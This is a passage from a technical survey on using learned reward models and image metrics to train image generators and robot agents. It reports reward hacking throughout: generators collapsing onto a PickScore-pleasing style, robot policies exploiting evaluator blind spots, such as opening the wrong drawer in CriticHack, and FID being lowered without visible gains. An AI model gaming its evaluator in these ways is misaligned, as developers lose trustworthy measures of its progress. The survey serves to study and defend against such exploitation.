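where t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (a finished image), v is the model's prediction of the direction from image to noise, n̂ is the noise it estimates in xₜ, and ε is fresh noise. Since t decreases, Δt is negative. The term with n̂ removes a little more of the old noise than usual, and the last term replaces it with new noise. In theory, the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same as before, but the sampler can now take many different paths.

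The amount of fresh noise, σₜ, needs tuning. Too little noise made the images in a group too alike, which slowed learning, and too much degraded the images until they all scored zero. Liu and colleagues also found that training on rougher images, made with 10 denoising steps instead of 40, was more than four times faster and reached the same final reward, because the method only compares images within a group. The trained model still uses 40 steps when it generates images for users.

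*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains both image and video generators. It starts all the images in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and exploitation of the reward in video generation. Each update also skips a random 40% of the denoising steps to save time.

When there are several reward models, DanceGRPO computes an advantage for each and adds the advantages together. Adding raw scores would give more weight to whichever model happened to use the larger scale. The benefit of a second reward model was clear for FLUX, a flow-matching generator:

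| FLUX trained on | HPS | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS alone made FLUX worse at following prompts, and Xue and colleagues describe the images as unnatural and "oily". Adding CLIP made the HPS gain smaller but improved every other score in the table. In contrast, training on HPS alone raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker generator, from 0.421 to 0.521, perhaps because it had more room to improve before raising HPS began to lower GenEval.

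### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The GenEval reward uses an object detector to check the image against the prompt. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. The text reward is 1 minus the share of wrong characters in the image's text. The third reward is PickScore.

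They ran each experiment with and without a KL penalty, which is easy to compute here. At each denoising step, the trained and original models both choose from a bell curve of the same width, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two centres:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_original‖² / (2 · variance)

Doubling the distance makes the penalty four times as large.

In the table, the task score comes from the reward used in training. Liu and colleagues computed the other three measures on a general set of prompts, using evaluators not used in training. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates visible defects such as blur and damaged texture.

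| Reward | KL penalty | Task score before | Task score after | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
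| PickScore | No | 21.72 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For GenEval and text accuracy, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered task scores, although training took longer. The GenEval reward itself does not penalise ugly images, since an object detector can recognise four giraffes in an ugly picture.

With PickScore, the quality measures barely differ between the two versions. But without the penalty, the generator settled into a single style and produced nearly identical images from different starting noise. The table does not show this loss of variety because its measures score one image at a time. The penalty prevented the loss, though Liu and colleagues found that the generator still occasionally exploited the reward on some prompts.

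Xue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of DanceGRPO because it made little difference to performance in their tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Flow-GRPO. The PickScore rows show that average scores can hide a loss of variety, so Xue and colleagues could have missed one if they judged performance by average scores.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval may overstate the improvement, since the same detector supplied both the reward and the test score. Other results suggest that much of the improvement was real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, the spatial layout score rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the texture score fell slightly. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the model's accuracy with five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%.

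### How the two routes compare

| | Gradient through the evaluator | Scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | DDPO, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO |
| Information from each image | A correction for every pixel | One number |
| Backward pass | Through the evaluator, the decoder and K linked steps | Through separate denoising steps only |
| Usable rewards | Differentiable ones | Any number, including pass or fail |

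The gradient method needs far fewer images. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPS v2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same four processors. Clark and colleagues had found a larger gap with the aesthetic predictor.

However, DDPO is a relatively weak score-only method. When Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS, the score rose from 0.239 to 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL, which uses gradients, and 0.365 with DanceGRPO, a newer score-only method. A newer score-only method can therefore match the final score of a gradient method, though these figures don't show how much computation each one needed.

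Backpropagating through a reward model takes a lot of memory for video, so methods that use only the model's score have an advantage there. The memory-saving techniques used in DRaFT and AlignProp have mostly removed this problem for images.

The clearest difference is the range of usable rewards. The gradient route can be adapted to some rewards that look unsuitable. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and used an object detector's confidence to remove people from pictures of a market. But counts, spelling errors and written verdicts have no useful gradient. DanceGRPO learned even when Xue and colleagues replaced the HPS score with 1 for images scoring above 0.28 and 0 for the rest.

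It is less clear whether gradient-based or score-only training makes an evaluator easier to exploit. A gradient shows exactly which pixel changes raise the score, including changes people can't see, and training on it can fail quickly, as when AlignProp collapsed within two passes. Score-only training can reinforce outputs that exploit a weakness only after the generator happens to produce them. But Flow-GRPO also lost its variety without a KL penalty, so the slower, score-only route doesn't guarantee protection against exploitation.

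Faster progress isn't always reward exploitation either. When models were trained on HPS v2, people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's for quality 82% of the time and for matching the prompt 64% of the time. To compare the risk of exploitation more fairly, researchers could train both kinds of method to the same score and then measure image variety and human preference.

### Reward models in released generators

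In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that generators in commercial use mostly relied on ReFL or on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images without a policy gradient. They attributed this to the instability of earlier policy-gradient methods when trained on large sets of prompts. Less than a year later, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reviewed many extensions to Flow-GRPO and found that text-to-image generation was the most active area.

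*JoyAI-Image* (2026), the technical report of a model that both interprets and generates images, describes training that mainly followed Flow-GRPO, including the KL penalty, on a large and varied pool of prompts. The developers used several reward models, including one for aesthetic quality and one for the match between image and text, and report that the combination improved both. This fits the results for FLUX, where a second reward model corrected some of the damage done by the first.

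Developers may also choose a reward model for its stability. For video, Xue and colleagues rejected one candidate because its scores fluctuated too much. They used VideoAlign instead to score visual quality and motion, but dropped its score for how well the video matched the text, which also fluctuated too much. The published gains therefore cover only the qualities that the chosen scores measured reliably enough for training.

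Knowing what a reward model is meant to measure is not enough to predict its effect. Clark and colleagues trained the same generator on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPS v2, using the same 45 animal prompts. All three reward models are based on CLIP and human judgements of images, yet the resulting pictures looked quite different. HPS v2 in particular led to brighter colours and less realism.

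## Frozen vision-language models as rewards for agents

An image generator produces the picture that the evaluator scores, whereas an agent produces only actions, such as a robot's joint movements, and a simulator or the physical world determines what the camera shows. A network called the policy chooses each action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Developers have traditionally written the reward formula by hand, but this is hard for a goal such as kneeling.

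A frozen model that compares pictures with text can replace the reward formula. At each step, the program embeds a camera image, compares it with a sentence describing the goal, and uses the similarity as the reward. No gradient passes back through the environment, so the agent learns from the scores alone, as in policy-gradient training. The agent also can't edit the image's pixels directly, so it can raise the score without achieving the goal only through physical actions, such as taking a misleading pose or blocking the camera.

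### CLIP and the kneeling humanoid

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without any further training. With E_T and E_I for its text and image networks, the reward for a state s is

R(s) = cos( E_T(goal), E_I(image of s) )

The agent maximises R(s₀) + γ·R(s₁) + γ²·R(s₂) + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Every step earns a reward, so the agent gains most by reaching a high-scoring pose early and holding it.

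In the main experiment, a simulated humanoid trained for 10 million steps on each of eight poses. Each goal was a short phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the researchers kept the first wording they tried. The humanoid learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, with a 100% success rate on each. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

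These tasks had no correct reward to check against, so one author watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The author judged the episodes independently of CLIP's score, although the team had used that score to choose which version of each policy to test. The team calls the procedure very basic and possibly biased.

More realistic rendering improved the reward. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. In a simple task where a car must climb a hill, training failed with the usual line drawing but succeeded once the car and hill had realistic textures. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, and plain simulator images may differ too much from these for it to score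 them reliably.

CLIP's size mattered even more. The success rate on kneeling was 0% with the three smaller versions and 100% with the largest. Yet the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling images improved smoothly with size. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore turn complete failure into success, though this result comes from one task and two training runs.

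### Goal-baseline regularisation

A CLIP embedding also contains information unrelated to the goal, such as the look of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove it with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, baseline and image, each scaled to length 1. Draw a line through b and g, and let p be the point on it closest to s:

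p = b + t·(g − b), where t = (s − b)·(g − b) / ‖g − b‖²

The point p is at the baseline when t = 0 and at the goal when t = 1. The regularised reward is

R = 1 − ½ · ‖ α·p + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2·(s·g) for vectors of length 1. For other values, the vector inside the bars can be rewritten as (p − g) + (1 − α)·(s − p). The first part runs along the line and the second is perpendicular to it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

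R = 1 − ½ · [ (1 − t)²·‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)²·‖s − p‖² ]

The method keeps the full penalty for distance along the line and reduces the penalty for distance away from it, to a quarter at α = 0.5 and to nothing at α = 1. Since all three vectors have length 1, t also simplifies:

t = ½ + (s·g − s·b) / ‖g − b‖²

At α = 1, the reward therefore depends only on the image's similarity to the goal minus its similarity to the baseline, so a change that raises both equally has no effect.

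For example, suppose the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so ‖g − b‖² = 0.4. An image of the robot kneeling has a similarity of 0.28 with the goal and 0.24 with the baseline. A clearer image of it standing has 0.30 with both, so the ordinary reward is higher for standing. With α = 1, t is 0.6 for kneeling and 0.5 for standing, which gives kneeling the higher reward, 0.968 against 0.950.

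The line may leave out information that matters, so the researchers treated α as a tunable setting. Regularisation had a limited benefit. It brought the scores closer to human labels of kneeling, mainly for the smaller CLIP models, but the five perfect results came without it, and it did not make the three less successful tasks succeed.

### MineCLIP and thresholded rewards

An alternative is to adapt the evaluator to the agent's environment. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already trained MineCLIP, a CLIP-style model for the game Minecraft, on YouTube videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP compares a sentence with a 16-frame clip, so its score can reflect movement as well as appearance.

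Agents trained with MineCLIP hunted a cow successfully in 83.5% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for a hand-written reward. The hand-written reward worked better for shearing a sheep, with 52.3% success compared with 12.1% for MineCLIP. Success rates often varied by tens of percentage points between training runs. Ordinary CLIP scored 0% on all eight tasks with an exact test of success, perhaps because Minecraft's blocky graphics look unlike photographs. On these tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP also received a reward from the game when they succeeded. For open-ended tasks such as digging a hole, MineCLIP estimated the success rate, so those results are not independent.

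At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, kept CLIP frozen and gave the agent no true rewards. They turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward by comparing the goal with a list of other possible goals:

P(goal) = exp( cos(image, goal)/τ ) / Σ over all goals l on the list of exp( cos(image, l)/τ )

reward = 1 if P(goal) > β, otherwise 0

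Suppose τ = 0.01, β = 0.9, and the image has cosine similarities of 0.30 with the goal and 0.27 and 0.25 with two alternatives. P(goal) is then 0.95 and the agent gets the reward. If the similarity with the goal were 0.28, P(goal) would be 0.71 and the reward would be zero. The episode ends at the first reward, so the agent can't build up a high total by staying close to the goal. But the method needs a list of plausible alternatives.

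The agents learned to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. Their true success rose with CLIP's reward but stayed below it, so CLIP was rewarding some failures. Baumli and colleagues did not see true success fall while the reward kept rising, though they note that this holds only within their training budget. Larger CLIP models again gave better rewards. Describing the result ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better than giving a command ("Open [app]"), probably because captions on the web tend to describe what a picture shows.

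### Rewards for change since the first frame

A single image doesn't show what the agent has done. If a drawer was already half open, the agent should get no reward for it. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses R3M, a frozen model trained on first-person videos of people. R3M takes the first frame, the current frame and a sentence, and scores how well the sentence describes the change between the frames.

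Even when a robot performed a task expertly, the vision-language model's score fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Adeniji and colleagues concluded that the score was too noisy to teach a task by itself. They used it only for pretraining, where it made up 10% of the reward and novelty made up the other 90%, and then trained the agent on the true task reward. These agents learned faster than those that started from scratch.

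Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, returned to ordinary CLIP and subtracted the current image's similarity to the first one:

Φ = 0.7 · cos(image, goal) − 0.3 · cos(image, first image)

Suppose the first image has a cosine of 0.24 with the goal. Its cosine with itself is 1, so Φ = 0.7 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.132. In a later image, the cosine with the goal is 0.27 and the cosine with the first image is 0.90, so Φ rises to −0.081. More than half of that rise comes from the later image differing from the first, which could happen just because an arm moved in front of the camera.

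The team tested Φ on 24 images from successful simulated episodes. Φ rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one stage of a task to the next. An alternative score, obtained by having a vision-language model describe each image and then compare the description with the goal, rose in 12. This difference is too small to show which is more accurate, but Φ is clearly faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image compared with 2 seconds. The descriptions also sometimes included progress that had not happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. CLIP also had trouble with this task, because the peg was only about seven pixels wide in the image it received.

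Agents trained with Reward-Zero learned faster and more steadily, but they also received the usual hand-written reward. The experiments therefore support using CLIP to supplement a hand-written reward but don't show that it can replace one.

### Large Reward Models and the cost of a query

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with pretrained models. Many use vision-language models, often after extra training on robot videos.

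In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL on videos from 24 sources and then froze it. They made three versions. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, another predicts whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal. The training labels came only from each frame's position in its video, so a frame halfway through a successful video was labeled 0.5.

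The policy already succeeded on 55.6% of simulated manipulation tasks before this training began, and the frozen model was queried once every 10 steps as the policy continued to learn. The progress version raised success to 58.9%, close to the 60.7% reached with a reward computed from the simulator's internal state. The same model without fine-tuning gave 54.4%, and summing the three versions' rewards gave 55.3%. Each figure comes from a single trained policy and varies by roughly two or three points between test runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

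A progress or completion query took 340 to 410 milliseconds, and a comparison of two frames took about 7 seconds because the model first wrote out its reasoning. Training ran for about 768,000 steps, which required 76,800 queries. Run one at a time, that many progress queries would take nearly 8 hours, and that many comparisons more than 6 days. CLIP would take about 6 minutes at Reward-Zero's speed.

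On real robots, Wu and colleagues avoided this delay by scoring recorded attempts afterwards. They trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones, with the following success rates over 60 trials per task:

| Task | Before | Attempts chosen by Qwen3-VL | Attempts chosen by the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
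| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull out a tissue | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The general-purpose model made the policy worse on two tasks. It may have given high scores to poor attempts, which the policy then copied.

### When the evaluator rewards a task that was not done

A false positive rewards behaviour that doesn't achieve the goal, while a false negative gives no reward when the agent succeeds. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated both errors and found that false positives lowered the agent's final score more. A false positive encourages the agent to repeat the wrong action, whereas after a false negative it keeps exploring.

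The researchers traced many false positives to cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings can be close even though the outcomes are different. Scores also stayed high when they negated the instruction, cut out part of the task or changed the order of its steps. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents stuck to the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected those that needed precise timing. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

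More capable models have not removed the problem. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour and using a vision-language model's progress estimates as the only reward. Robots trained with GPT-5 succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini 3 Pro did so on 5. In many of the failures, the model's estimate of progress was high while true success was near zero, because the policies had found situations that the model misjudged. For instance, the model might mistake an object hidden by the gripper for one that had been lifted, or an object merely close to the gripper for one that had been grasped.

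SOLE-R1, the researchers' own model, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its training included episodes with deliberate mistakes, and removing those episodes made the reward easier to exploit. In a manual review of 100 attempts across the models, the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's was reporting success when the images showed otherwise. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events such as a first touch, so some policies received too little reward to learn from.

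A rising success rate doesn't rule out false positives either. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using two frozen robotics reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. At the start, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one instead in 14.1%.

| Reward | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, percentage points |
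|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own check of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer gave the starting policy's successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored much higher than the usual failure, in which the robot achieved little. Robometer still looked accurate overall because most failures were of the usual kind and scored low. In a related test, its standard success threshold classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of true successes.

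For the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues returned the drawers not named in the instruction to their original positions in the simulator after each attempt, then rendered the images again and scored those. This almost eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures, so the increase had come from the reward for moving the wrong object. The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's check.

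### Benchmarks in 2026

Most benchmarks test reward models on recorded videos, without training an agent. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced one that compares a model's 1-to-5 grade for a finished attempt with the correct grade. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error, 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691), GPT-5 (0.811) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.851). But it was not a reliable training reward. It increased wrong-drawer failures in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and in Wu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policy trained with it ended at 53.4%, slightly below where it started.

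The prompt also affects the result. *D&A* (2026) reports that general-purpose models tend to score failed attempts as progress because they are biased toward predicting that the robot will succeed. Its method has the model describe what happens in the video and define complete success before giving a score. With no extra training, this method matched or beat reward models fine-tuned on robot data.

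Another common test checks whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores, but an evaluator whose scores simply rise with time would also pass. Liang and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or completes a step and then undoes it. They tested 27 evaluators. The best ranked finished attempts well enough to select training examples, but their step-by-step scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. When the only camera view that could settle the question was missing, none of the 27 indicated that the evidence was insufficient.

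## When the network that trains a model also grades it

Robotics researchers can compare an evaluator's score with what the robot did. Image generation has no such record of success, so researchers usually measure progress with another automatic score. That score often comes from the network that trained the generator, or from one with similar training, which makes it much weaker evidence of progress.

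### Why a score stops being evidence

A score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the quality people care about and e is the evaluator's error. Suppose generator A has a quality of 6, generator B has a quality of 5, and the error is 0.2 for both. A scores 6.2 and B scores 5.2, so the ranking is correct. A developer then trains B on this score. Training raises s in whatever way is easiest, which in this case increases B's quality to 5.5 and its error to 1.5. B's score has risen by 1.8 to 7.0, but its quality has risen by only 0.5. B now ranks above A, even though A's quality is still higher.

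Training and grading can overlap in three ways. In direct reuse, the same network trains the model and grades it. With shared data, the training and grading networks are different but learned from the same examples, so they tend to make similar errors. In indirect selection, the developer scores several versions of the model and keeps the one with the best score, although the metric sends no gradient to the model.

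The VGG network in LPIPS and the Inception network in FID both learned ImageNet's labels, so using FID to grade a generator trained with LPIPS means that the training and grading networks share data. The two CLIP models in GLIDE also shared data. Guidance from one raised the score from the other, but people preferred images made without CLIP.

Indirect selection is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary testing. Suppose ten saved copies of a model all have a true FID of 3.0, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest measurement will be about 2.85 on average. Measuring the chosen copy again with new images removes this error, but not a consistent bias in Inception's features.

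Early measurements can also be a poor guide to the final result. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared training runs with different random seeds. When it ranked them by recall, computed from Inception features, the ranking at every earlier checkpoint had a correlation below 0.6 with the final ranking.

Developers also use FID to choose settings. In *Consistency Models* (2023), Song, Dhariwal and colleagues searched for the intermediate noise levels that gave their sampler the lowest FID. Such a search may not improve the pictures. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the setting with the lowest FID can produce the worst individual images, as scored by ImageReward.

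### ImageNet classes in FID

FID uses 2,048 features from near the end of Inception-v3. The network computes its ImageNet class scores directly from these features, each as a weighted sum plus a constant. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examined how this affects FID for photographs of faces, since ImageNet has no class for a person or a face.

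"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more image, and used the gradient to find which parts of that image affected FID most. These parts usually lay outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties, which have ImageNet classes while faces do not.

If FID depends heavily on such classes, a developer should be able to lower it by choosing images with the right mix of them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator:

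1. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight.
2. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID.
3. They drew 50,000 images from the set, using the weights as probabilities.

They then computed the same distance with features from other networks. The values in different rows are not comparable, but the percentage changes are.

| Network that supplies the features | Trained on | Random images | Selected images | Change |
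|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The selected images did not look clearly better, even though a 66% reduction in FID would normally count as a breakthrough. Images with the largest and smallest weights had visible defects about equally often. The ResNet-50 row shows the effect of training both classifiers on ImageNet. The selection used only Inception's features, yet the distance based on ResNet-50 also fell by more than a third.

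Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that such changes lie in FID's "perceptual null space": they alter FID without altering anything people can see. This is the reverse of a blind spot, where people see a difference that does not affect the score.

A comparison of two GANs suggests that the small change in the CLIP row is not just a sign that the CLIP-based distance is insensitive. Projected FastGAN's discriminator is built on an ImageNet classifier, while StyleGAN2's is not pretrained. The two models had about the same FID and recall, but Projected FastGAN's faces were clearly more distorted, and the CLIP-based distance was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. The 2021 paper that introduced Projected FastGAN also reported that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces.

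Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the pretrained discriminator led the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details, which lowered its FID. But the two GANs also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. A cleaner test would change only the data used to pretrain the discriminator.

They still consider FID useful for detecting failed training and tracking the progress of a single run. When comparing designs or training methods, they recommend confirming any gain with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet's classes.

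### Consistency models without LPIPS

This advice soon influenced the choice of a training loss. A consistency model turns noise into an image in one step. To train one directly on images, Song and colleagues add two different amounts of the same noise z to an image x and push the model f to give the same output for both:

L = d( f(x + σ₂·z), f(x + σ₁·z) ), with σ₂ > σ₁

The output for the less noisy input serves as the target. Song and colleagues chose LPIPS as the distance d because it gave much better results than pixel distances when they trained a consistency model from an existing diffusion model. But they judged those results mainly by FID.

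Later that year, Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, stopped using LPIPS. They reasoned that FID could favour models trained with it because both depend on networks trained on ImageNet. LPIPS also made training more expensive, since each update had to pass gradients through an extra network. They replaced it with the Pseudo-Huber loss, which compares pixels directly:

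d(x, y) = √( ‖x − y‖² + c² ) − c

This loss behaves like squared error for differences much smaller than c and like the plain distance for much larger ones. Song and Dhariwal set c to 0.00054 times the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives about 0.03 for the 32 × 32 colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With c = 0.03, increasing the difference from 0.04 to 0.4 raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.37, or about 19-fold, whereas squared error would grow 100-fold. A few large errors therefore have less influence, and the size of the weight updates varied less during training.

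The FIDs below are for images generated in one step:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, original method | 8.70 | 13.0 |
| Pseudo-Huber, improved method | 2.83 | 4.02 |
| Pseudo-Huber, improved method, network twice as deep | 2.51 | 3.25 |

Besides changing the loss, Song and Dhariwal stopped using an averaged copy of the model to produce the targets, and changed the noise levels and how they were weighted. When they applied the first of these improvements to every loss, LPIPS still gave a clearly better FID than squared error. The Pseudo-Huber loss overtook LPIPS once they also divided the noise range into more steps.

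Song and Dhariwal did not measure how much LPIPS had distorted FID. The evidence from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues concerned a GAN's discriminator, so extending it to LPIPS is plausible but untested. But if FID does favour LPIPS, the Pseudo-Huber loss outperformed LPIPS on a measure biased against it, which makes the result more convincing. Song and Dhariwal also left GANs with ImageNet-pretrained discriminators out of their comparison tables.

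Their choice did not become standard practice. Pixel MeanFlow, for example, still trained with LPIPS in 2026 and measured the benefit with FID.

### Training directly on FID

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues used FID as the training loss. They took the statistics from many recent images and the gradients from only the latest batch. When they instead computed FID from each batch of 1,024 images alone, which is too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, training worsened a small Pixel MeanFlow model's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

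Suppose one feature has a mean of 2.0 in real images and 2.3 in the last 50,000 generated ones. The next batch might happen to have a mean of 1.9, and a loss based only on that batch would push the feature up. A loss based on the larger set would correctly push it down, using the gradient through the current batch.

One version of the method keeps a queue of features from recent images. With 50,000 images in the queue, FID fell to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 worked less well because many of its features came from outdated versions of the generator.

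The other version stores only running averages:

μ_new = β · μ_old + (1 − β) · μ_batch

The program treats μ_old as a constant. It updates the average products of features in the same way and uses them to compute the covariance. With β = 0.999, each batch contributes one thousandth of the new average. This version reached an FID of 0.81 with the same amount of training as the queue version.

The method works with features from any network, or from several networks combined. Raw distances differ enormously in size between networks, so Yang and colleagues divided each distance by its own current value, treated as a constant. This makes a 1% reduction count about equally for every network.

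### The six-network ratio

Yang and colleagues also needed a way to compare the results. For each network φ, they divided the generator's distance from ImageNet's training images by the distance of real validation images, which ImageNet keeps separate from the training images:

ratio_φ = FD_φ(generated, training) / FD_φ(validation, training)

Real validation images therefore have a ratio of 1. The final measure, FDr⁶, averages the ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, SigLIP 2, CLIP and MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images.

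All the trained models in the table started from the same Pixel MeanFlow model. None of them used CLIP in training.

| Network in the loss | FID | SigLIP 2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Six-network average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Starting model | 3.31 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
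| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by 76% but the six-network average by only 21%. Training on SigLIP 2 features raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but cut the six-network average by 57%.

The average includes the network used in training, so it is also partly a case of direct reuse. Training on SigLIP 2 lowers the mean ratio over the other five networks from 10.23 to 6.30, a reduction of 38%. The average also weights the networks very unequally, with SigLIP 2 and CLIP making up about two thirds of the starting model's total and Inception about 2%. Even a large improvement in FID therefore barely changes the average, whatever its effect on the images.

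### Two readings of the lower FID

Training on FID improved the images. The mean ratio over the five networks not used in training fell from 16.04 to 12.88, and Yang and colleagues judged the images better than the starting model's.

But FID no longer ranked the models reliably. The small generator scored 0.81, better than the 1.68 scored by real validation images. This is possible because FID compares only the mean and covariance of the features. For example, four 1s, five 3s, five 4s and four 6s have exactly the mean and standard deviation of a fair die, so their Fréchet distance from the die is zero, although 2 and 5 never appear. Eighteen real rolls would almost always have a slightly different mean or standard deviation, and therefore a larger distance.

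*What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates the same weakness with images. The experiment started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of the Inception features matched ImageNet's. The resulting images still looked like noise but had a better (lower) FID than real images, 24.7 against 58.6. Both values are high because they come from sets of only 512 images.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures. They report that models trained on newer networks had a higher FID but drew objects with better structure.

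The two measures diverged more sharply when JiT, which normally takes 50 steps, was converted into a one-step generator. For the largest JiT, training on Inception features lowered FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but raised the six-network average from 7.66 to 10.18. The conversion was still useful because the new model was much faster, but a reader who saw only the FID would think the pictures had improved too.

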